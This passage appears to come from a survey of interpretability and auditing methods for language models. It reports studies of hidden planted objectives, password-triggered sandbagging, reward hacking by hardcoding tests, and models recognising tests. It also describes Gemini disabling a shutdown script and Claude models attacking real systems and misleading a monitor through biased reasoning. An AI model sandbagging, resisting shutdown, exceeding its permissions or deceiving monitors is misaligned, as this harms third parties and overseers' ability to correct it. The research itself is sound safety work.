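The result shows that people can find a planted objective in a model that hides it. But a contest with only one model can't show how often a method works. The teams also could not raise a false alarm, because the contest included no harmless models. The same people can't repeat the contest, since they now know the answer.

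### White-box and black-box tools in AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can start afresh each time. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. For each behaviour, they trained two versions on conversations that demonstrate it and two on invented documents that describe it. They then trained every version not to confess. For half of them they used only examples of discreet answers, and for the other half they also penalised confessions, which made those models more secretive.

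The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion without the chat format, with many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
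| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box, and without the helper model they did no better than chat. The white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, those trained on documents and only on discreet answers. Text completion reached 86.6% on the same models, probably in part because continuing a raw document resembles their training. The white-box tools lowered the success rate by an average of almost four percentage points on models that had also learned from penalised confessions.

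White-box tools helped in some cases. On one model sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. Two of the black-box tools each raised this to 15. No white-box tool helped find the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. Having the model write user messages exposed it, because the imaginary users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic.

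A tool can also supply the right evidence without improving the investigation, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. For example, one model faked solutions to programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty harmed the investigation, since steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The percentages therefore measure the tool and the investigator together, and a more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might learn more from the same readings.

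### The UK institute's contest on sandbagging

The UK AI Security Institute included harmless models in its contest, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to decide which ones hid their abilities in tests. The two that did, Cedar and Oak, had learned to imitate a much weaker model unless the input contained a password. Oak did so only in hacking exercises, and its password was a change in the number of spaces used to indent the description of its tools.

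The red team gave two of the harmless models odd habits to make them look suspicious. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. To win, it had to assign a probability of guilt of at least 90% to each guilty model and at most 50% to each harmless one.

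| Model | Truth | Blue team's probability of guilt, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hides its abilities on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hides them in hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, a small model padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

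The blue team was right about one of the five models in the first phase and two in the second. Calling all five guilty would also have been right about two. After the first phase, the team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

Most of the team's errors came from relying on transcripts and prompting. Cedar had learned to copy a weak model, so its mistakes looked like a weak model's. The team found Yew's failures suspicious, even though Yew was a weak model that behaved identically to the reference model they already trusted. Prompts meant to draw out hidden ability improved some harmless models more than they improved Cedar.

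The deception probes did better. Their scores were clearly higher for Cedar across many tests, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on this. The probes also responded to double negatives and failed on Oak. The most useful method was to train each model on one correct solution and see how much it improved. This exposed Cedar. The team didn't have time to try it on Oak, where it would have raised the score on the hacking exercises by about 35 points. It also raised the harmless Baobab's score on a science test by ten points, so an improvement alone doesn't prove that a model was deliberately underperforming.

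White-box tools thus compared better with black-box ones here than in AuditBench. One likely reason is that many of AuditBench's behaviours show up in ordinary conversation, whereas Cedar's text contained almost no clues. The rules also favoured the probes, because the red team could train its models to fool black-box monitors but not white-box detectors. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* evaluates ten methods, some of them only after the contest. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate detection rates for any method because they had only ten models, including five from an easier trial round, and a single blue team.

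### The Model Organism Lottery

The AuditBench results varied with how the researchers had trained the models, but the behaviours also differed in strength, and a stronger behaviour may be easier to find. Szablewski and colleagues separated the effect of training method from the effect of strength. They made 61 organisms from two models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, and gave each organism one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions.

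They used seven training techniques. Three of them train a finished model further, one on example conversations, one on invented documents, and one on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The last is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Three more are versions of these that mix in an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, repeats a stage of the model's original training with some of the data altered to fit the quirk, which is closer to how a quirk might arise by accident.

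Within each family of organisms, the researchers adjusted the training until the quirk appeared about equally often on relevant prompts. Nearly all variants were within six percentage points of the integrated one. On irrelevant prompts, the quirk appeared in 0.14% of responses on average. The researchers also checked that a language model couldn't identify the quirk from ordinary outputs on unrelated topics, and excluded a group of submarine models that failed this check.

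They then measured how easily four white-box methods revealed the quirk. Most of the tests used the difference between the organism's activations and those of the model it came from:

- An activation oracle answered questions about activations from unrelated prompts, and a language model that didn't know the quirk tried to infer it. The score was the share of correct answers.
- The researchers steered the organism with the average difference. One language model guessed the quirk from the resulting text, and another rated the guess from 1 to 5.
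- The logit lens and the Jacobian lens each turned the difference into words. The score was the total probability of quirk-related words among the top 100. Nobody had to guess the quirk here, so these two tests were not blind.

The scores varied widely between organisms that behaved almost identically. No technique was consistently the easiest to interpret, and the ranking changed with the quirk, the method and sometimes the underlying model. Reshuffling the training data made little difference to the cake organisms, so chance in training is unlikely to be the main cause of the variation. The integrated organisms ranked last or second to last in nearly every comparison with oracles and steering, but not always with the logit lens.

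The researchers also made 96 "students" by training a clean model on the outputs of either an organism built from the other base model or a model only prompted to show the quirk. Students of trained organisms were much harder to interpret when the behaviour was equally strong.

| Source of the quirk | Correct identifications with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| The seven techniques, on average | 41.1% |
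| Integrated DPO | 10.8% |
| Student of an organism trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Student of an organism trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Student of an organism trained with DPO | 5.6% |

Realistic training may hide a quirk by leaving fewer traces of the training texts in the model's activations. Adding a quirk to a finished model usually means training it on a narrow set of oddly written texts, and the activations may carry traces of those texts as well as the quirk. A method can then succeed by detecting the traces. Integrated training spreads the quirk through varied data, and a student sees only its teacher's ordinary answers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest this explanation for the students. Dilution alone can't explain the effect, because mixing in unrelated data lowered the oracle's score in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and left it about the same in four.

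Test results can also depend on how much training has damaged the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of these organisms and found that the logit lens revealed more in those that had kept more of their general ability. The correlation with scores on a knowledge test was 0.76. A lens can therefore fail because clumsy training has degraded the organism, and the test would then understate how well the lens works on a healthy model. In their own organisms, which had biases in medical reasoning, better-preserved models revealed more about a racial bias but less about a gender bias. Nobody yet knows how to correct a score for the way an organism was made.

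### Behaviours that nobody planted

Success on model organisms may not carry over to ordinary behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI investigator look for surprising behaviour in models' responses to a large collection of mostly real user prompts, then edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

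These experiments had known answers even though no behaviour had been planted. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read each transcript and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour, with or without help from activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders. All three tools had helped in earlier contests with planted behaviours. Here, none improved the predictions for either of the two target models, even when models from two other companies made the predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. The natural language autoencoder's outputs gave the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

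Unlike in an auditing contest, the predictor already knows the behaviour and has to judge its cause. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded steering and patching, which could have come close to running the experiment. Still, when the behaviour is ordinary and a transcript is available, the result gives no reason to expect these three tools to help.

### Designing a known-answer test

A white-box tool needs to be compared with a strong black-box method. In AuditBench, the white-box tools looked useful on the easiest models when compared with plain chat, but not when compared with well-supported text completion. The black-box method can be quite simple. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted flaws in 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. GPT-6 Astra, using only the models' predictions, found the flaw in 69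 of 72 runs. A purpose-written script found all 24 flaws, though the people who wrote it knew which three kinds of flaw to look for.

Researchers should also train the same behaviour into several model organisms by different techniques, including an integrated or distilled one, and match how strongly the behaviour appears across them. They should check that the organisms can still hold a normal conversation. They should also report results separately for each technique, because an average over easy and hard organisms mostly reflects how many of each they made.

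Keeping auditors blind requires more than withholding the answer. Before their first run, Liu and Yang noticed that error messages from their query tool revealed the layer of code that added the flaw, so they removed this clue. They also decided beforehand how to judge answers. Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders on Cedar and Oak after the contest and found some suspicious features, but they already knew the answer by then, so they rightly don't count this as a detection. Tuning a tool on the same model organisms later used to test it creates the same problem.

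Finally, the auditors need to be tested on clean models too, and false alarms have to count against them. AuditBench has no clean models and doesn't penalize an investigator for nine wrong guesses out of ten. In Liu and Yang's study, GPT-6 Astra reported 1,089 problems that a program could check, and 60% of them failed a test that was fixed in advance. Most of these were real irregularities too small to pass, but 15% of the 1,089 described something the researchers couldn't find in the model at all. Some of the clean models should have harmless peculiarities, because the harmless models in the trial round had no peculiarities and the blue team raised no false alarms.

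A handful of clean models isn't enough. If an auditor clears all *n* of them, the highest false-alarm rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With three clean models, as in the institute's contest, this limit on the false-alarm rate is 63%, so even a perfect record would not have ruled out that the method flags most clean models. Getting the limit below 5% requires 59 clean models with no false alarms.

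## Combining methods to investigate one behaviour

Suppose that a deployed model does something alarming, such as deleting files that its user wanted to keep. The developers need to know why, and no single method is likely to tell them. It makes sense to begin with the methods that take the least work, because each step shows what to look for in the next:

1. Read the transcripts, including the model's written reasoning, and write down every explanation that fits.
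2. Reproduce the behaviour by running the model many times from the same point, to see whether it is typical or a rare accident.
3. Change one part of the context at a time, choosing changes for which the explanations predict different results.
4. If the explanations disagree about what the model represents, such as whether it recognises a test, look for that in the activations.
5. Change those activations and see whether the behaviour changes.
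6. Trace the property back through training. This takes the most computation, and it requires a reliable measure of the property to follow across checkpoints.

Investigators can stop as soon as they have ruled out the rival explanations that would call for a different response. For example, a model that deleted the files because it misread an ambiguous instruction needs a clearer prompt, while one that deleted them to hide a mistake needs different training.

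### Trying the simplest method first

Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend much the same order in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post. Their rule, "method minimalism", is to start with simple methods such as prompting, reading the chain of thought, probing and steering, and turn to complicated ones only when these fail.

The researchers' main example is a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved mathematics problems and sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The model's reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied. They ended the investigation without examining any activations.

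That was reasonable, since a model determined to preserve itself would probably have kept resisting at least some of the time. But the result doesn't distinguish confusion from a strong drive to finish tasks that a firm order can override. The explanation also may not apply to other models, because Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

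Critics of this approach object that if researchers judge every method by a score, a trick that suppresses a behaviour will count as much as an explanation of it, and researchers will drop work that explains something without raising the score. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that the field of AI had already done this when it turned to deep learning and put the study of cognition on hold to pursue more legible metrics. Nanda and colleagues accept that a metric can mislead, and say that researchers can test an explanation by using it to predict what some change will do. This answers the objection only if rival explanations make different predictions.

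Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works in a looser order. According to Nanda and colleagues, it explores with features, probes and steering until it understands what is going on, and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. Its study of models recognising tests began when researchers wondered what would happen if they steered a model towards thinking it was in real use.

### Test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

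Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic gave it 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for instance by destroying evidence against itself. It never did, but in over 80% of its responses it remarked that the situation looked like a test. Fortune (2025) quoted it telling researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." The perfect score could mean that the model was well behaved, or that it behaved well when it noticed a test. The responses alone could not show which explanation was right, because a model can suspect a test without saying so.

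Researchers used a sparse autoencoder in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* to compare the finished model with a checkpoint from early in post-training. The features that had strengthened most on various sets of test scenarios included those for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text. Features had hardly changed on ordinary documents. For one set of 100 scenarios, the researchers measured the features only on the prompts, so the features could not have been responding to the model's own remarks about tests.

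They also exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and an older model by choosing each token from altered logits:

amplified logits = new logits + α(new logits − old logits)

With α = 0 the model is Sonnet 4.5, and with α = 1 the difference between the two models is doubled. The amplified model's outputs mentioned tests more often and earlier, in one case in a scenario that Sonnet 4.5's output had not called a test. This hints at recognition that Sonnet 4.5 doesn't express, but doesn't show that this recognition affects its behaviour.

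The researchers suppressed 14 directions, one at a time, by steering against each one at every token. Ten were autoencoder features, and the other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

| Condition | Responses that mention a test | Misaligned actions in 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unchanged | Over 80% | 0 |
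| One of the 14 directions suppressed | Significantly fewer in every case | Mostly 0 or 1–5, at most 8–9 |
| One of ten random features suppressed | Somewhat fewer | 0 |
| Sonnet 4 (the previous model), unchanged | Not given | About 11 |

The random features had the same length as the ten chosen features, so the comparison makes it unlikely that just any sufficiently strong push would have caused the misbehaviour. This control is weaker for the four vectors from prompt pairs, because their lengths varied. The 8–9% is the highest of 14 results, at strengths chosen to make the effects as visible as possible without garbling the text, so it probably overstates the effect of a typical direction.

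The effect also varied between tests. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression raised misaligned actions from zero to one or a few, while Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40%. On scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. Recognising tests therefore explains part of Sonnet 4.5's good results, but probably not most of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing from outside the company in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, reached a similar view because the model had also improved in situations where it could not have known it was being tested. Even with its recognition suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as its predecessors or better, so Nanda and colleagues go further than the evidence when they write that the original tests were measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment.

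The change in behaviour has several possible explanations. The direction that represents "this is a test" might also represent something about ethics, so that suppressing it weakens both. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out. Steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without writing anything about whether it should, which is unusual when unsteered models misbehave.

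It is also unclear how much these features matter without steering. The researchers took 1,000 responses from the earlier checkpoint and excluded those that mentioned a test. In the rest, the strength of four features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. The researchers found no sign that the model was trying to fool its testers, and suggest that noticing a test may just remind it of its ethical principles. Anthropic's assessment of the newer Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internals largely distinguish tests from real use, with modest effects on behaviour so far.

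The study also partly supports the objection to metrics. All 14 directions made the model talk less about tests, but several did not change its behaviour. Researchers who measured only how much the model talked about tests would have counted all 14 as successes.

### Anthropic's two assessments of the 2026 incidents

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's.

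*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published within a week of the incidents' discovery, relied mainly on the models' written reasoning. Mythos 5 had repeatedly called the internet a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

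In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It now attributed the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models read evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The July assessment had begun with the simplest method, as Nanda and colleagues advise, but did not test the explanation that method suggested.

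In one of the new tests, fresh copies of Mythos 5 were shown each piece of evidence from the run separately and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. They judged 79% of it to be real, whereas the model had clearly said so for about 1% during the incident. For the internal research model, in the period when it was debating the question, the figures were 66% and 31%. These gaps show that the models could recognise the evidence, but the gaps probably overstate the bias, because the fresh copies were asked directly and had not seen the prompt that ruled out internet access.

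The researchers then edited the transcripts and reran the models from important moments. In the table, "went ahead" means that Mythos 5 or Opus 4.7 acted against the real target, or that the research model did not back off within ten actions.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Runs in which the model went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| | Signs that the system is real | About 45% |
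| | A plain statement that the system is real | 0% |
| Internal research model | None | 94.5% |
| | A fictional name in place of the real company's | 100% |
| | A neutral sentence at the start of its reasoning | 86% |
| | A sentence there saying that the system is real | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| | A record showing that the target is an established business | 67% |
| | A notice that access is not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
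| | A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The results for Mythos 5 are the best evidence against the July explanation. When there were signs that the system was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet the model went ahead just as often. If it had acted mainly because it believed it was in a simulation, doubt should have made it hesitate. It stopped only when it was certain the system was real, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of runs.

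Permission mattered for Opus 4.7, but more evidence that the target was real made almost no difference, as one would expect, because the model had already called the target real in its reasoning.

The research model's case changed most between the two assessments. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model had recognised a real company and stopped. When the researchers reran the model from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Inserting the neutral sentence raised this rate to 14%, so some of the effect of an inserted sentence may come from the interruption itself.

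Another experiment suggests that the models' own recent activity made them more likely to continue. When Mythos 5 was reminded to stay within the exercise, it stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three turns since the reminder.

Reruns from the middle of a transcript include the model's earlier misbehaviour, which may encourage more of it. Anthropic therefore also built a simulated version of the exercise and ran models in it from the beginning. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake. Because the situation really was simulated, these runs can't show how often the same model would do harm after mistaking a real system for a fake one.

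### Where the methods disagreed

The investigators also interrupted the transcripts to question the models, and the answers often contradicted the reasoning or one another. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that this might affect real systems. By the time it published, it almost never did. It acknowledged possible harm about twice as often (27% versus 13%) when the question was described as a private note that operators would not read. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of its answers that it had permission to attack the company, but when the investigators asked who had given it permission, it always conceded that it had none. The concession doesn't show what Opus 4.7 had assumed before the question, because a model that gives way under pressure would also have conceded.

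Evidence from the activations was weaker. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. Words such as "probably" scored high at 11.6% of positions where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text. Natural language autoencoders described the environment as real in 44 of the 234 actions where the model's text called it simulated. These results could reflect unspoken doubt, but Anthropic gives no comparable control for the second figure, and the autoencoders' output often includes made-up details.

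The autoencoders also described some of the models' answers as rationalisations. For Mythos 5, this happened consistently in 4% of the answers that called its actions harmless. But a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise the text of the answer. The research model's answers allow a slightly better comparison. Such descriptions appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would stop if the target were real but then carried on, and did not appear reliably in answers where it accepted that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic treats all of this as suggestive at most. Unlike in the Sonnet 4.5 study, the researchers did not change the models' internal states, so they could not test whether any hidden doubt affected the models' behaviour.

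Despite the July mistake, Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But Mythos 5's reasoning also misled an automated monitor, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the reasoning was visible and about 50% when it was hidden. The reasoning apparently led the monitor to treat everything as unreal.

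The search for a cause in training was inconclusive. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late, so this stage doesn't seem to have rewarded them overall. The most direct evidence came from continuing the training of one checkpoint in two ways. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased. One continuation, the final Mythos 5, averaged 4.1, and the other, trained on more tasks that reward respecting boundaries, averaged 2.8. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of Mythos 5's training and now calls this a mistake. The comparison suggests that adding these tasks reduces the bias, but it doesn't show where the bias came from.

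### A checklist for reading an investigation

- How did the investigators find their cases? Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident, which it found in August. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.
- Did they have the complete record? *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public data on incidents usually leave out the reasoning text and browsing history that could reveal the cause.
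- How often does the behaviour recur, both from the same point and from a fresh start? The research model's decision to stop looked reassuring until somebody repeated it.
- Which rival explanations does the report name, and did any experiment give a result that one of them could not have predicted?
- Does a claim about what the model believed rest on anything besides the model's own words?
- Do the experiments have controls, such as neutral edits, random steering directions and a rate of false alarms?
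- Does a claim about training rest on a changed training run, or only on examples that resemble the behaviour? METR, an independent evaluator, also wants investigators to ask whether the planned fixes address the root cause, as The Decoder reports.
- Can outsiders check the work? METR asks for the ability to run the models, read complete transcripts and interview staff. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had agreed to an initial eight-week METR investigation, with wide access to transcripts and employees.
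- Does the report say where its methods disagreed, and which result would change its conclusion?

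## Whether mechanistic interpretability can be the whole discipline

Anthropic's second assessment of the 2026 incidents relied mostly on edited transcripts and repeated runs, with some evidence from activations and none from circuits. Researchers would disagree about whether the work on activations counts as mechanistic interpretability. So whether mechanistic interpretability can be the whole discipline depends partly on how broadly the term is defined.

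### What the name covers

*Mechanistic?*, a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, distinguishes four uses of the word "mechanistic." In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic work has to make a causal claim about the model. In the broad technical sense, it includes any study of the model's internals. The word also has two social meanings: it can refer to one community of researchers, which formed apart from the language researchers already studying similar questions, or to interpretability research in general.

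Barez and colleagues define mechanistic interpretability as work that studies a network's internals, such as its activations, components or weights, and intervenes on them to establish cause and effect. A probe alone doesn't meet the second condition, but it can become part of a mechanistic study once researchers erase the direction it found or steer along it. Training data attribution doesn't qualify, because it traces a behaviour to training texts without examining the computation in between. The survey covers it anyway, since investigators increasingly use the two together, as they did with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered in Russian.

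In its strictest sense, mechanistic interpretability covers only reverse-engineering. By that standard, steering a model away from refusals doesn't qualify, because it leaves the steps of the computation unknown. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda and colleagues, accepts that its own approach is no longer mechanistic interpretability and adds that the label doesn't matter.

| Method | Reverse-engineering | Internals plus intervention | Any study of internals |
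|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit analysis | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Steering or erasure without a known circuit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Probes and lenses alone | No | No | Yes |
| Similarity scores between models | No | No | Yes |
| Comparing activations across checkpoints | No | Only with an intervention | Yes |
| Training data attribution | No | No | Doubtful |
| Behavioural experiments | No | No | No |

If "mechanistic interpretability" means all interpretability research, it is the whole discipline by definition, which doesn't help anyone decide which experiments to run. The question has substance only if the term means reverse-engineering. People who disagree about that question have worked closely together. For example, Neel Nanda, Jack Lindsey and Stella Biderman now pursue quite different programmes, but all three co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with Sharkey and colleagues.

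### The case for complete reverse-engineering

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. One of Gao's reasons is that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out why a model does something puzzling. Without that knowledge, a researcher is like a programmer who can't read the code, and so has to try changes until the symptom goes away instead of looking for the fault.

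Gao also expects understanding to last longer than fixes found by trial and error, which may fail when developers change how they build or train models. Gao writes that many pragmatic approaches will certainly break at some point and the people using them hope they will last long enough.

A common objection is that nobody can measure progress towards "full understanding". Gao concedes that the term has no precise definition but says researchers can still measure progress, for instance by whether they are finding simpler circuits that faithfully reproduce a behaviour. In 2025 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which most weights had to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For several simple tasks, they found circuits small enough for a person to follow. But sparser weights made the models less capable, and the researchers struggled to keep the circuits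 legible in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Barez and colleagues mention another reason to recover mechanisms, unrelated to safety. A network trained on chess or Go may have found solutions that its developers never thought of, and people could learn from them.

### Cammarata's argument that neurons are legible

Much of the pessimism about reverse-engineering neural networks comes from neurons that respond to several unrelated things. If superposition causes this, researchers have to study the network through a sparse autoencoder, and every error in the autoencoder carries over into the explanation.

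In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's 26,000-word essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* set off a wide debate by challenging the superposition hypothesis. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the original evidence for superposition and now argues that researchers misread it. The best-known example came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier, in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. If the network had been storing the car feature there, later neurons should have read that combination back out, but according to Cammarata none do. Another famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the essay.

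Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. In the retrained network, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones used coarser categories rather than mixing unrelated things together. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for all cars where a larger one had several for different kinds.

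For language models, the essay reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weights model. The audit counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an automated study that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that, even by its most generous measure, only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model were interpretable.

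Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed responses to what the essay calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron extends its original function to related cases during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". An investigator who examined the neuron only after training might think it had two unrelated functions.

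Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying on the exact percentages, which depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. Some readers were enthusiastic, and one called it the most important AI paper of the year. Chris Potts of Stanford University said it was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

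"Hunch" seems too harsh for the image models, since Cammarata changed the architecture and the last layer became legible. It is fairer for the language models, where the evidence so far is mostly an audit. Those percentages would be more informative if compared with the same count for a network with random weights, because Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks can also be described well.

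Hilton's figure, which was not measured, is compatible with Cammarata's, because knowing what each part responds to is different from knowing how the parts produce a behaviour. Engineers fully understand every transistor in the MOS 6502 processor, but Jonas and Kording's analyses still didn't reveal how the chip runs Donkey Kong. If Cammarata is right, researchers have good units to start from but still have to work out the computation.

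Goodfire's later work goes somewhat beyond labelling. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, raised the loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that the model relies mainly on a small share of its neurons for any given token. testingthewaters welcomes the result but points out that researchers originally wanted interpretability to anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations. A neuron's label comes from texts that somebody chose to examine, and an average loss barely reflects rare inputs, so neither would necessarily reveal what a neuron does when a sleeper agent's trigger appears.

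### The case against making it the main goal

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott rejected the whole approach in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that AI models are complex systems, like the weather or a mind, whose behaviour can't be explained by a short account of their parts. A large model's weights can fill a terabyte, and it may be impossible to compress them into an explanation a person can grasp without losing what matters. They recommend working from the top down, by reading and steering patterns spread across many neurons.

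This argument works better against explaining everything at the smallest scale than against looking for mechanisms at all. Cells are complex systems too, and biologists have worked out how they copy DNA. But there is evidence that explanations of large models tend to be incomplete. In 2023 Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, answers multiple-choice questions. They found attention heads that seemed to identify the correct option by its place in the list, but this only partly explained what the heads did when the usual letters A to D were replaced with random ones.

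Google DeepMind's team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal in 2025, citing disappointing progress in its own work and elsewhere. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists the obstacles:

- Models represent features in superposition, sometimes spread across layers.
- Sparse autoencoders and similar methods leave a large error that shows no sign of going away.
- Self-repair makes the results of interventions hard to read.
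- Models now sample long texts, converse over many turns and use tools, so the algorithm to explain is far more complicated than the choice of one token.
- Models designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to replace the leading ones.

If Cammarata's account holds for language models, it would remove the first obstacle and make the second less important, since researchers could study neurons directly. It would not help with self-repair or long interactions.

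The team also regrets how it measured progress. It spent the first half of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations with few features, but learned little about whether the autoencoders were useful. It learned more by trying them on tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post, Nanda says autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but probes and steering vectors do better when researchers already know which concept they are looking for.

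This experience is a warning for Gao's position, because a measure can improve for months without anyone understanding models better. Circuit size is a somewhat better measure than reconstruction error, since a person can read a small circuit and test it. But a circuit is still easy to shrink by leaving out backup components. Nanda's team would judge reverse-engineering by what people can do with the findings, and would accept a correct prediction about a model as one such use.

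DeepMind's choice also depends on its priorities. The team wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the possibility that AI will match human abilities within two to five years. Someone who expected more time, or who wanted to understand networks for their own sake, could reasonably choose differently. The team calls complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't claim that it is impossible.

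Biderman and colleagues object on different grounds, arguing that even a perfect description of a finished network would not explain how training produced it, or let developers predict, redirect or design what the next network learns.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

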